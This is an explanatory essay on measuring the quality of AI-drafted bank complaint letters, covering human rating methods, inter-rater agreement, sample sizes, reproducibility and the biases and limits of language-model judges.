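With yes-or-no verdicts, the bank can calculate an acceptance rate directly, but a letter with one clumsy sentence counts the same as a perfect one. A scale, for example from 0 to 6, records such differences. However, one officer may give a 4 where another gives a 5, and the bank still has to decide which scores count as acceptable.

Officers may find it easier to say which of two letters is better. The usual way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and assumes that

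P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the strengths of systems A and B. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. Many leaderboards convert them to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A lead of d points on that scale means a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points.

If B also beats a third system, C, 60% of the time, A should be about 141 points ahead of C and beat it 69% of the time. The bank can therefore rank many systems without comparing every pair. The prediction fails if preferences are circular, for instance if officers prefer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its accuracy. The bank also can't get an acceptance rate from comparisons alone, because A could beat B 60% of the time whether officers would accept nearly every letter from both systems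 or almost none.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points. The bank's rubric might give three points for correct facts, two for the right remedy, one for a clear next step and one for tone. Officers' marks on each criterion would show why a letter failed. But a letter that quotes the wrong balance could still get four points out of seven, so the bank would have to fail a letter for some errors, whatever its total. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people are not good at giving a single number for how well a long answer meets a complex rubric. Marking each criterion separately should make the task easier.

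Professional translators often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters mark each error and label its type and severity instead of choosing an overall score. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, a minor error adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it is a punctuation error, and a major error adds 5. A passage too garbled to analyse adds 25. Raters mark at most five errors per segment (usually a sentence), and lower totals are better. If the bank adopted these weights, a letter with a wrong balance, two clumsy sentences and a misplaced comma would score 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1.

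Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. That weight doesn't measure how much harm an error does. The bank would need its own weights, since a wrongly refused refund is surely worse than five clumsy sentences.

The rating format matters less for ranking systems than for grading single texts. When professionals scored translations on a 0–6 scale, their ranking of systems mostly agreed with the MQM ranking. On individual segments, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only about 0.5.

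### Professionals, crowd workers and users

Freitag and colleagues also compared professional translators with crowd workers, people recruited online for short paid tasks. Both groups rated the same English-to-German translations on the same scale, and a separate group of professionals marked errors with MQM. These are the scores for five of the ten sets of translations:

| | Crowd (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Professionals (MQM, lower is better) |
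|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human translation A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human translation, heavily paraphrased | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine system | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Weakest machine system | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The professionals' scores covered a range four times as wide as the crowd's. The crowd workers also preferred the best machine system to the paraphrased human translation, while the professionals rated the paraphrase much higher. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easy to rate. For Chinese to English, crowd workers rated one machine system highest, but professionals using the same scale placed it seventh out of ten.

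The official WMT ratings for Chinese to English, also by crowd workers, correlated negatively with the MQM ranking. This comparison is less controlled, because the crowd workers judged translations against a human reference, while the professionals judged them against the Chinese original.

Using trained raters probably matters more now that machine translation has improved, because the remaining errors are harder for an untrained reader to notice. A crowd worker could tell the bank whether a letter is polite, but probably not whether it applies the refund policy correctly.

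Expectations can influence ratings too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people use one of six language models to create an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms. They told a third of the participants that their model was better than it was, and another third that it was worse. Before the tasks, the first group rated their model's intelligence at an average of 5.46 out of 7, and the second group at 4.79. The difference was smaller after the tasks but did not disappear.

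The quality of what people produced depended on the model they actually used, and what they had been told made no significant difference. Changes in their opinions of the model were related to whether it had met their expectations, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two measures of opinion, where 0 means no relationship. The coefficients for the quality of what they produced were −0.01 and 0.11, neither statistically significant.

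This may understate how much performance matters. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Grades this noisy would hide part of any real relationship. People were also rating their general impression of a model, and an officer who checks one letter against an account record may be less suggestible. Still, the bank can easily hide the model's name from raters. It should be more careful with customer satisfaction surveys, because customers who have read about the bank's "advanced new assistant" are not rating it blind.

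### When AI influences the raters

An online rater can paste a letter into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's answer, so the bank may be paying for human verdicts and getting an AI judge's. This does the most harm when the bank uses the verdicts to check an AI judge. If a fifth of the raters copy the judge's verdict and the others agree with it on 80% of letters, the bank will measure 84% agreement instead of 80%.

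Morabito and colleagues set several traps for automated participants. They put a button on each task page that people couldn't see but browser software could, hid keywords in the page and searched the conversation logs for them, and looked for signs of automation in the browser. After reviewing every submission by hand, they removed and replaced ten participants for automated or low-effort work. Such traps catch software that fills in the page, but not a person who consults a chatbot on a phone. The bank has more control over officers in its own offices.

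Honest raters can also give too much weight to a machine's opinion if they see it first, an effect called anchoring. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) on the common arrangement in which a person sees a system's assessment and then confirms or changes it. People usually went along with the system even when it was wrong.

Suppose an AI judge wrongly passes 40 letters that an officer working alone would reject. If the officer sees the judge's verdicts first and accepts half of these mistakes, the review will find only 20 of them, and the bank will underestimate the number of such mistakes by half. If the bank then uses the officer's corrections to improve the judge, it will train the judge to treat the other 20 letters as acceptable. Officers should therefore record their own verdict before they see the machine's. This is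 slower, and it removes the main advantage of having the machine go first.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two officers grade the same 200 letters. Each accepts 90% of them, and they agree on 85%:

| | Officer B accepts | Officer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Officer A accepts | 165 | 15 |
| Officer A rejects | 15 | 5 |

An agreement of 85% sounds good, but two officers who accepted 90% of letters at random would agree almost as often. They would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the letters and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieve:

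κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The low figure reflects a real problem. Officer B rejects only five of the 20 letters that officer A rejects, so the bank can't rely on either of them to pick out the bad letters. Yet both officers accept 90% of the letters, which shows that raters can agree closely on a system's overall quality while hardly agreeing on which of its outputs are bad.

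Kappa also depends on how common bad letters are. If each officer accepted half of the letters and they still agreed on 85%, kappa would be 0.70. A rule requiring a kappa of at least 0.6, say, would therefore be much harder to meet for a good system than for a mediocre one. Reporting the whole table is more informative than reporting kappa alone.

Cohen's kappa works for two raters who grade the same items. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing verdicts, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. The formula is

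α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same item and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two verdicts in the data. On a five-point scale, the bank might count the squared difference, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as 1, and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. For the yes-or-no verdicts in the table, Dₒ is 0.15 and Dₑ is 0.1805, so alpha is also 0.17.

Agreement is often modest even among trained professionals. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between pairs of MQM raters of about 0.58 for English-to-German translation and 0.41 for Chinese-to-English, and reports that simpler rating methods did significantly worse.

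### Mistakes and legitimate disagreement

Officers can disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking a payment in the account record. If the bank points out the payment, the officer will probably change the verdict. They can also disagree because they weigh things differently, and then neither will change their verdict. One may think an apology admits too much, while the other thinks a letter without one is rude.

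To tell the two apart, the bank can slip some letters into an officer's pile again a few weeks later. If the officer gives the same verdict 97% of the time but agrees with a colleague only 85% of the time, carelessness can't explain most of the disagreement. (Over longer periods, an officer's standards may change as well.)

Unclear tasks add to the disagreement. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where raters lack the context to know what somebody meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. "You charged me again" is ambiguous because the customer could mean a second fee or a duplicate payment, and officers need the account history to tell which. "Polite" is vague, and the bank can define it more clearly in its guidelines. Even then, careful officers will reasonably disagree about some letters.

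Borderline letters, for which either verdict is defensible, cause trouble when the bank uses human verdicts to choose an AI judge. Suppose officers grade 120 letters, of which 20 are clearly bad and 100 are borderline. Officers who must choose a verdict usually accept the borderline ones. Judge X rejects all 20 bad letters and accepts 60 of the borderline ones. Judge Y accepts everything. X matches the officers' majority verdict on 80 letters, or 67%, and Y on 100, or 83%. The bank would therefore choose Y, even though Y accepts every bad letter and all of X's verdicts are defensible.

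*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies this problem on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Judges selected by the usual method, in which raters must choose a single answer, performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by a method in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. In the bank's example, officers would mark both verdicts as reasonable for the 100 borderline letters, and X would score 100%.

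Clearer instructions can also save money. In simulations for the same paper, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings on an underspecified one.

### How many letters

Suppose that officers would accept 70% of one model's letters and 73% of another's. The number of letters per model that the bank needs to detect the difference is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

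The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Here n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1971) / 0.0009, or about 3,550 letters per model. Rating the 7,100 letters from both models, at two minutes each, would take about 237 hours. If the second model's rate were 80%, about 290 letters per model would be enough.

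The formula assumes that the models answer different complaints. If both answer the same ones, their scores tend to rise and fall together, because some complaints are harder for any model. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two verdicts on each complaint, the bank needs about 1,780 complaints, which halves the reading. This is a good reason to run every model on the same sample.

### How many officers

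Reading more letters doesn't help if the panel is too small. An officer may be stricter than most, and will be just as strict on the 4,000th letter as on the first. If K officers each grade the same N letters, the variance of the estimated acceptance rate is

σ²(item)/N + σ²(rater)/K + σ²(residual)/(NK)

The first term comes from differences between letters, the second from differences in strictness between officers, and the third from everything else. Increasing N shrinks the first and third terms but leaves the second unchanged.

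Suppose the overall acceptance rate is 85%, and individual officers' rates have a standard deviation of 6 points. The rater variance is then 0.0036, and the remaining variance might be 0.05 for letters and 0.074 for the residual:

| Design | Verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 officers, all grading the same 400 letters | 1,200 | 3.7 points |
| 3 officers, all grading the same 4,000 letters | 12,000 | 3.5 points |
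| 12 officers, all grading the same 100 letters | 1,200 | 2.9 points |
| 12 officers, each grading 100 different letters | 1,200 | 2.0 points |

With three officers, rating ten times as many letters barely improves the estimate. Keeping the total at 1,200 verdicts but dividing them among 12 officers helps much more, especially if each officer reads different letters.

The standard error of 1.8 points calculated earlier for one officer and 400 letters therefore applies only to that officer's own standard. If the result is used to estimate what complaints officers in general would accept, the standard error rises to about 6.3 points, and the margin of error to roughly 12 points either way instead of 3.5. Differences between officers affect a comparison of two models less, because a strict officer will usually be strict with both. Freitag and colleagues therefore advise using the same raters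 for the corresponding outputs of different systems. The six professionals who rated their Chinese to English translations gave average error scores between 3.50 and 6.27, though they didn't all mark the same documents.

Ignoring differences between raters also makes results look more certain than they are. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used real ratings to simulate comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one. In one set of social media comments, the same raters had judged all 20 comments in each batch. An analysis that ignored the batches could detect the difference in accuracy with 500 ratings, but one that accounted for them needed 2,500.

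Researchers disagree about whether to collect more items or more ratings of each one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. In simulations, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading ratings over more items beat concentrating them on fewer at all 15 combinations of budget and dataset tested, and significantly so at 14. A second extra label on the same item still helped, but on each of three datasets it improved predictions less than half as much as the first extra label.

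Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that, for many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item were too few, and a fixed budget could give more reproducible results if spent on fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Homan and colleagues scored models on how closely their answers matched the average human response to each item, which required an accurate average for every item. The study of stable rankings only required an average over all the documents, where errors on individual documents cancel out. Pandita and colleagues' simulations partly fit this explanation. In two of their three datasets, measures that compare the whole spread of opinions worked best with 40 to 100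 ratings per item. Simple accuracy worked best with one rating per item on the social media comments, but with 40 or more on the other two datasets.

To estimate an acceptance rate, the bank should have many officers grade different letters, with each letter graded once. It needs several officers to grade each letter if it wants to find out whether an AI judge is right about particular letters.

### Repeating a study with new raters

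The formula for panels implies that a second study with new raters could give quite different results. The ReproHum project has tested this directly by having laboratories repeat published human evaluations using the original materials. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023) had already reported "worryingly low" reproducibility in the field, both for scores and for the conclusions drawn from them.

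Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight new attempts to reproduce parts of six studies:

| What people judged | Raters in each study | Pairs of systems ranked as in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary was most informative | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase was closest in meaning | 120 in each repeat | 6 of 6, in both repeats |
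| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Which summary of a long document was better | 4 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Whether a scientific definition contained errors | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Random rankings would match on half of the pairs, so the last three results are poor. In the original study of definitions, both raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' outputs. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. For the rewritten sentences, the system that came first in the original study came last in the repeat.

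The readability study shows that an acceptance rate can depend on who does the rating. The new raters put all three systems in the same order as the original raters did but gave them much lower scores. The score for the system proposed in the original study fell from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5. A bank with a pass mark of 4 would have approved that system using the original panel and rejected it using the new one.

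Belz and colleagues reviewed 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025 and found that results tended to be more reproducible with more raters, fewer possible answers, and comparisons instead of direct scores. These features weren't randomly assigned, so the pattern may be partly due to something else, such as easier questions. Comparisons also have the advantage that an unusually harsh panel can't make every system lose, whereas it can lower every system's score on a scale.

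A reproduction can fail even when nobody did poor work. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) note in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* that otherwise identical experiments can give different results because they use different samples of items or raters. With only two raters, as in the study of definitions, large differences are to be expected.

### The objection that raters are too noisy

If raters agree so little, it seems odd to call their verdicts ground truth. Homan and colleagues question the common assumption that human responses are reliable enough to provide a single "gold standard". Freitag and colleagues found that many automatic metrics agreed with professional translators' MQM ranking better than the official WMT human ratings did.

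The objection is partly right, because raters' mistakes don't simply cancel out. Suppose 85% of letters deserve to pass, and officers give the wrong verdict on 10% of both good and bad letters. They will pass 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78% of the letters. With the same error rate, models with true pass rates of 70% and 73% would appear to have rates of 66% and 68.4%, and the bank would need about 6,000 letters per model instead of 3,550 to tell them apart. If the bank knows the error rate, it can correct the estimate: (0.78 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 85%. But to measure the error rate, it needs more reliable verdicts on some of the letters, perhaps from a group of senior officers who discuss each case.

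When officers disagree for legitimate reasons, there may be no single correct verdict on a letter. The bank wants to know how often a qualified officer would accept it, and if 60% would, then 60% is the correct answer. A random panel of qualified officers can estimate that share with a margin of error, as a poll estimates how people will vote.

Replacing the raters with automatic metrics wouldn't avoid the problem either. Freitag and colleagues could show that metrics did better than crowd workers only because they could compare both with professionals' ratings.

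The objection is strongest for questions of fact. Whether a scientific definition contains an error doesn't depend on who reads it, yet two pairs of raters, both allowed to search the internet, reached completely different conclusions about the same three systems. The bank should therefore rely on its records for facts such as a customer's balance.

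## Language models as judges

An AI judge can read a draft letter alongside the bank's policy and the customer's account record, as an officer does, and return a verdict within seconds. If the bank could rely on those verdicts, it could grade all 10,000 drafts every month without taking up its officers' time.

### How an AI judge works

For the bank, the process might look like this:

1. The bank writes a prompt that tells a language model to act as a complaints officer. The prompt contains the rubric and perhaps a few letters that officers have already graded.
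2. A program adds one complaint, the draft reply and any records an officer would consult.
3. The model writes its reasons, followed by a verdict in a fixed format that the program can read.
4. The program repeats this for every draft and calculates the share that passed. The bank can also put each letter to several models and take a majority vote.

The third step sometimes fails. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models graded comments on students' programs, and about 9.7% of their verdicts were unusable because the models had left out part of the required format or filled it in wrongly.

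Judges can also answer different kinds of question. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that scored one text on several criteria, chose the better of two texts, or checked whether a text contained a particular fault. To calculate an acceptance rate, the bank again needs a verdict on each letter.

The material a judge is given can matter more than the choice of model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that the passages didn't settle the question. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price range per square foot.

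Kumar and colleagues compared three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. They measured the judges' balanced accuracy on one collection of fact-checking tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so chance is 50%. The judges scored 56.5 to 58.7% without the source text and 77.5 to 79.5% with it. The bank's judge therefore needs the account record and the refund policy as much as the officers do.

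### The case for AI judges

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five language models and six Rwandan clinicians grade answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The clinicians cost $9.17 per answer, and the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, cost about 12 cents. At those prices, grading 10,000 letters would cost about $91,700 with human experts and $1,200 with the model.

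The judges were also more consistent than the clinicians. When a judge graded the same answers again, its two sets of scores had an average kappa of 0.90. The average kappa was 0.53 between different judges and 0.32 between clinicians.

AI judges can agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) report that two people comparing children's essays prefer the same one about 85% of the time, while an AI judge and a person do so 82 to 83% of the time. Christodoulou read the biggest disagreements and found that most came from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button. Both authors work for No More Marking, which runs AI-assisted assessments for schools, so they have an interest in the result.

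Judges seem to do best when the criteria are explicit. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge classified an AI system's answers to patients' questions about surgery, using the same four categories as physicians, and agreed with the physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.85). The bank could ask its judge whether a letter states the refund amount and the appeal deadline, rather than whether the letter is good. Someone would have to write these criteria for each kind of complaint, but the bank could reuse them for every model it tests.

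### Known biases

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between errors and biases. Errors come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, while biases occur when something irrelevant changes the verdict. In one example, a judge prefers a false answer, that 0.11 is greater than 0.9, because the answer cites an impressive-sounding reference work. The paper lists 12 such biases, including preferences for confident wording, attractive formatting and flattery.

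A judge that compares two texts may favour one because of its position. Pakull and colleagues gave six openly available models pairs of German hospital discharge summaries, then swapped the order. The models changed their choice on 17 to 34% of the pairs. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. The problem doesn't arise if the judge grades one text at a time.

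**Length.** In the Rwandan study, an increase of one standard deviation in an answer's length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 3.38 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 2.57 with Claude, and only 1.20 with either GPT-5 or the clinicians. The longer answers may also have been more complete, so this doesn't prove that judges reward padding. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of about 541,000 verdicts by 21 judges that found a negligible length bias. The bank can test its own judge by adding sentences that add no information to some letters and seeing whether their scores rise.

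**Own outputs.** Gemini's odds of giving a higher score were 1.66 times as great for answers from its own model family, and GPT-5's were 1.23 times as great. Clinicians favored answers by other clinicians more strongly, with odds 2.65 times as great. Some of these preferences could reflect real differences in quality, but it would still be prudent for the bank to choose a judge from a different family than the model that writes its letters.

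Language models can be too lenient as judges. Jain and colleagues had language models write comments to help high-school students fix 366 incorrect Python programs. Human experts checked the comments by six of the models. Most of the 14 language models tested as judges passed over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid ones. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

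A judge can also ignore irrelevant changes and still miss important ones. Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims, some of which changed only the style while others made the claim go beyond its evidence. When the judges' pass marks were set so that about 94% of the style edits left the verdict unchanged, only 32% of the edits that should have changed the verdict did so. The judges were better at detecting edits that extended a claim to more cases than edits that made it more certain. This would concern a bank, because replacing "may" with "will" in "we may refund the fee" turns the sentence into a promise.

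### Judges and clinicians in Rwanda

Williams and colleagues used 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. Two clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on every criterion, then discussed any scores more than one point apart. The judges received the same rubric and four examples of human scores. A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

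Claude did best, but it was equivalent on only four of the 11 criteria. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. A bank that switched from Gemini to GPT-5 could therefore see its pass rate drop sharply even though the letters hadn't changed.

The results were worst for demographic bias. Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score, even though the clinicians saw problems in some answers.

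A better prompt might have helped, since Williams and colleagues deliberately used a simple one without Rwandan clinical guidelines. They also point out that a judge that disagrees with the clinicians could be right. This matters in medicine, where whether a treatment works doesn't depend on what clinicians think, but it matters less for the bank, which has defined a good letter as one its officers would accept.

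### Why a judge's pass rate is not the acceptance rate

Let b be the true acceptance rate, p the judge's true positive rate (the share of good letters it passes) and q its true negative rate (the share of bad letters it fails). The judge passes a share p of the good letters and a share 1 − q of the bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of

bp + (1 − b)(1 − q)

Suppose officers would accept 70% of the letters, and the judge has rates like those in the study of student programs, with p at 96% and q at 25%. The judge will accept 0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 89.7% of them.

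The bank sees only the 89.7%. This gives it one equation with three unknowns, which has many solutions:

| True acceptance rate (b) | Good letters passed (p) | Bad letters failed (q) | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.7% | 100% | 100% | 89.7% |
| 80% | 97% | 39.5% | 89.7% |
| 70% | 96% | 25% | 89.7% |
| 50% | 98% | 18.6% | 89.7% |

To find out which row is true, the bank needs officers' verdicts on some of the letters the judge graded, so that it can measure the judge's mistakes and correct for them. It couldn't find out by having the judge grade more letters.

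Like officers' mistakes, a judge's mistakes make improvements look smaller. If p and q stay the same, the judge's pass rate moves by only p + q − 1, or 0.21 points, for each one-point change in the acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate rose from 70% to 80%, the pass rate would rise from 89.7% to 91.8%.

p and q can also change when the bank changes its model. Suppose a new model writes more persuasively, so that the judge rejects only 15% of its bad letters. If officers would accept 60% of its letters, the judge will accept 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 91.6%. The judge's acceptance rate is then 2 points higher than it was for the old model, even though the officers' rate is 10 points lower.

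The rate at which judge and officer agree can hide all this. In the study of student programs, only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge with p at 96% and q at 25% would agree with the experts on 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 91% of the comments. A program that passed every comment would agree with them more often, on 92.5%.

### Ranking models with an imperfect judge

If the bank only wants to know which of two models is better, a constant judge bias doesn't matter, since adding 10 points to both scores leaves the order unchanged. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the bias can vary from model to model even if the judge's agreement with the ground truth doesn't.

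Suppose the judge agrees with the officers on 90% of letters, and the officers would accept 70%. If every disagreement is a bad letter that the judge passed, the judge's pass rate is 80%. If every disagreement is a good letter that it failed, the pass rate is 60%. In general, with agreement r, the judge bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction, so agreement alone guarantees the correct ranking of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement, that is 20 points. For two models 2 points apart, the guarantee requires over 99% agreement on each.

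These are worst cases. In practice the two kinds of mistake partly cancel, but the bank needs human verdicts on letters from both models to tell by how much.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge weaker than the models it ranks can put them in exactly the wrong order. Suppose the judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and uses its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, even though B is more accurate.

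| | True score | Matches on the judge's 80 right answers | Matches on its 20 wrong answers | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 80 | 5 | 85 |

Model B loses a point each time it is right and the judge is wrong, so the better model gets the lower score. The proof assumes that each question has two possible answers and that the models get right everything the judge gets right. Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to judge ten leading models of 2024, its ranking was out of order but not fully reversed.

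Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in a larger set of models. Each judge gave inflated scores to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, and marked down more accurate ones. The bank is most likely to run into this problem when it tests a newly released model, which may be better than any judge it has. A weaker model could still be a useful judge, because judging a letter may be easier than writing one.

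### When a judge may replace a rater

An officer doesn't agree with colleagues on every letter either, so it would be unfair to demand perfect agreement from a judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask instead whether the judge matches the other raters at least as well as one of their own colleagues does. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. With three officers and 100 letters, it works as follows:

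1. Leave out officer A. For each letter, check how well A's verdict and the judge's verdict each match those of the other two officers.
2. Count the results. Suppose the judge matches them better on 18 letters, A matches them better on 12, and the two do equally well on 70. The judge is then at least as good as A on 88% of letters, and A is at least as good as the judge on 82%.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the officer's figure, because human verdicts cost more. If the bank sets ε at 10 points, the judge has to beat 72%.
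4. Test whether the judge's lead could be luck. Here the lead is 16 points after the allowance, with a standard error of about 5.5, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Without the allowance the lead would be 6 points, and the judge would not pass this step.
5. Repeat the comparison for officers B and C, and apply a stricter threshold to allow for having run several tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of officers the judge has beaten. If it is at least 50%, which here means two officers out of three, the bank may use the judge in place of an officer.

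Calderon and colleagues tried six language models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. That shows a suitable judge often exists, but it doesn't mean a judge picked in advance will usually pass.

A newer version of the test gives a better idea of how often judges pass. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one human verdict per item with the judge's and checks whether the raters' overall agreement falls by more than a small margin. This also works when different people rated different items, as in many of the paper's 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the 18 judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. With the best of five prompts for each judge, the figure rose to 47%.

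The original test can be too easy to pass when bad letters are rare. In the earlier example, two officers each accepted 90% of letters and agreed on 85%. A judge that accepted everything would match either officer on 90% of letters, more often than they match each other, so it would probably pass. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for such cases. Omar and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. If three officers disagreed as much as these two, replacing one of them with the accept-everything judge would lower alpha from 0.17 to 0.06, slightly more than the default margin allows. They advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there would be little shared judgement for the judge to preserve.

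Both tests need human verdicts. Three officers grading 100 letters each, at two minutes a letter, would take ten hours in total, which is a small amount of work if it lets the bank grade the rest by machine. But passing only shows that a judge can stand in for one typical officer. If it grades all the letters, the bank relies on a single grader, and any unusual strictness or leniency in that judge will affect the whole result.

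### Whether judges can check one another

The bank might hope to avoid even those ten hours by comparing several judges with each other. Surprisingly, this can work in theory. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes, and each is equally accurate on good and bad letters. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree on a share

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

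of the letters. If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of letters, the bank can work out each judge's accuracy without knowing a single correct verdict. Doubling each agreement and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each of these numbers is the product of two judges' values of 2a − 1. For the judge that belongs to the first two pairs, that value is therefore √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The other two judges come out at 80% and 70%.

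(Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreements, so the bank also has to assume that the judges are better than chance.)

If the best judge passes 66% of the letters, the true acceptance rate is (0.66 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 70%.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979, designed for human observers such as doctors. It lets each judge's accuracy differ between good and bad letters. The method starts with a guess at the correct verdicts, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates from that guess. It then revises the verdicts, giving more weight to the reliable judges, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Three judges are just enough, because their votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns: the acceptance rate, and p and q for each judge.

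If the assumptions held, the bank would learn its acceptance rate without any officer's verdict, which would refute, or nearly refute, the weak form of the claim about human raters. The problem is that the calculation assumes the judges make mistakes independently. If three judges made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree on every letter, and the calculation would give each an accuracy of 100%.

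Partly shared mistakes are just as hard to detect. Suppose officers would accept 60% of the letters, and another 10% refuse valid refunds so politely that all three judges tend to treat them as good. Measured against this mistaken standard, the judges are as accurate as before (90%, 80% and 70%), and their remaining errors are independent. Pairs of judges still agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the letters, and the best judge still passes 66%. The bank would again calculate an acceptance rate of 70%, which is 10 points too high, and the judges' real accuracies would be 82%, 74% and 66%. Adding more letters, or more judges with the same mistaken standard, would not reveal the problem. The scores for demographic bias in Rwanda look like a real example, since the judges agreed almost perfectly with each other but not with the clinicians.

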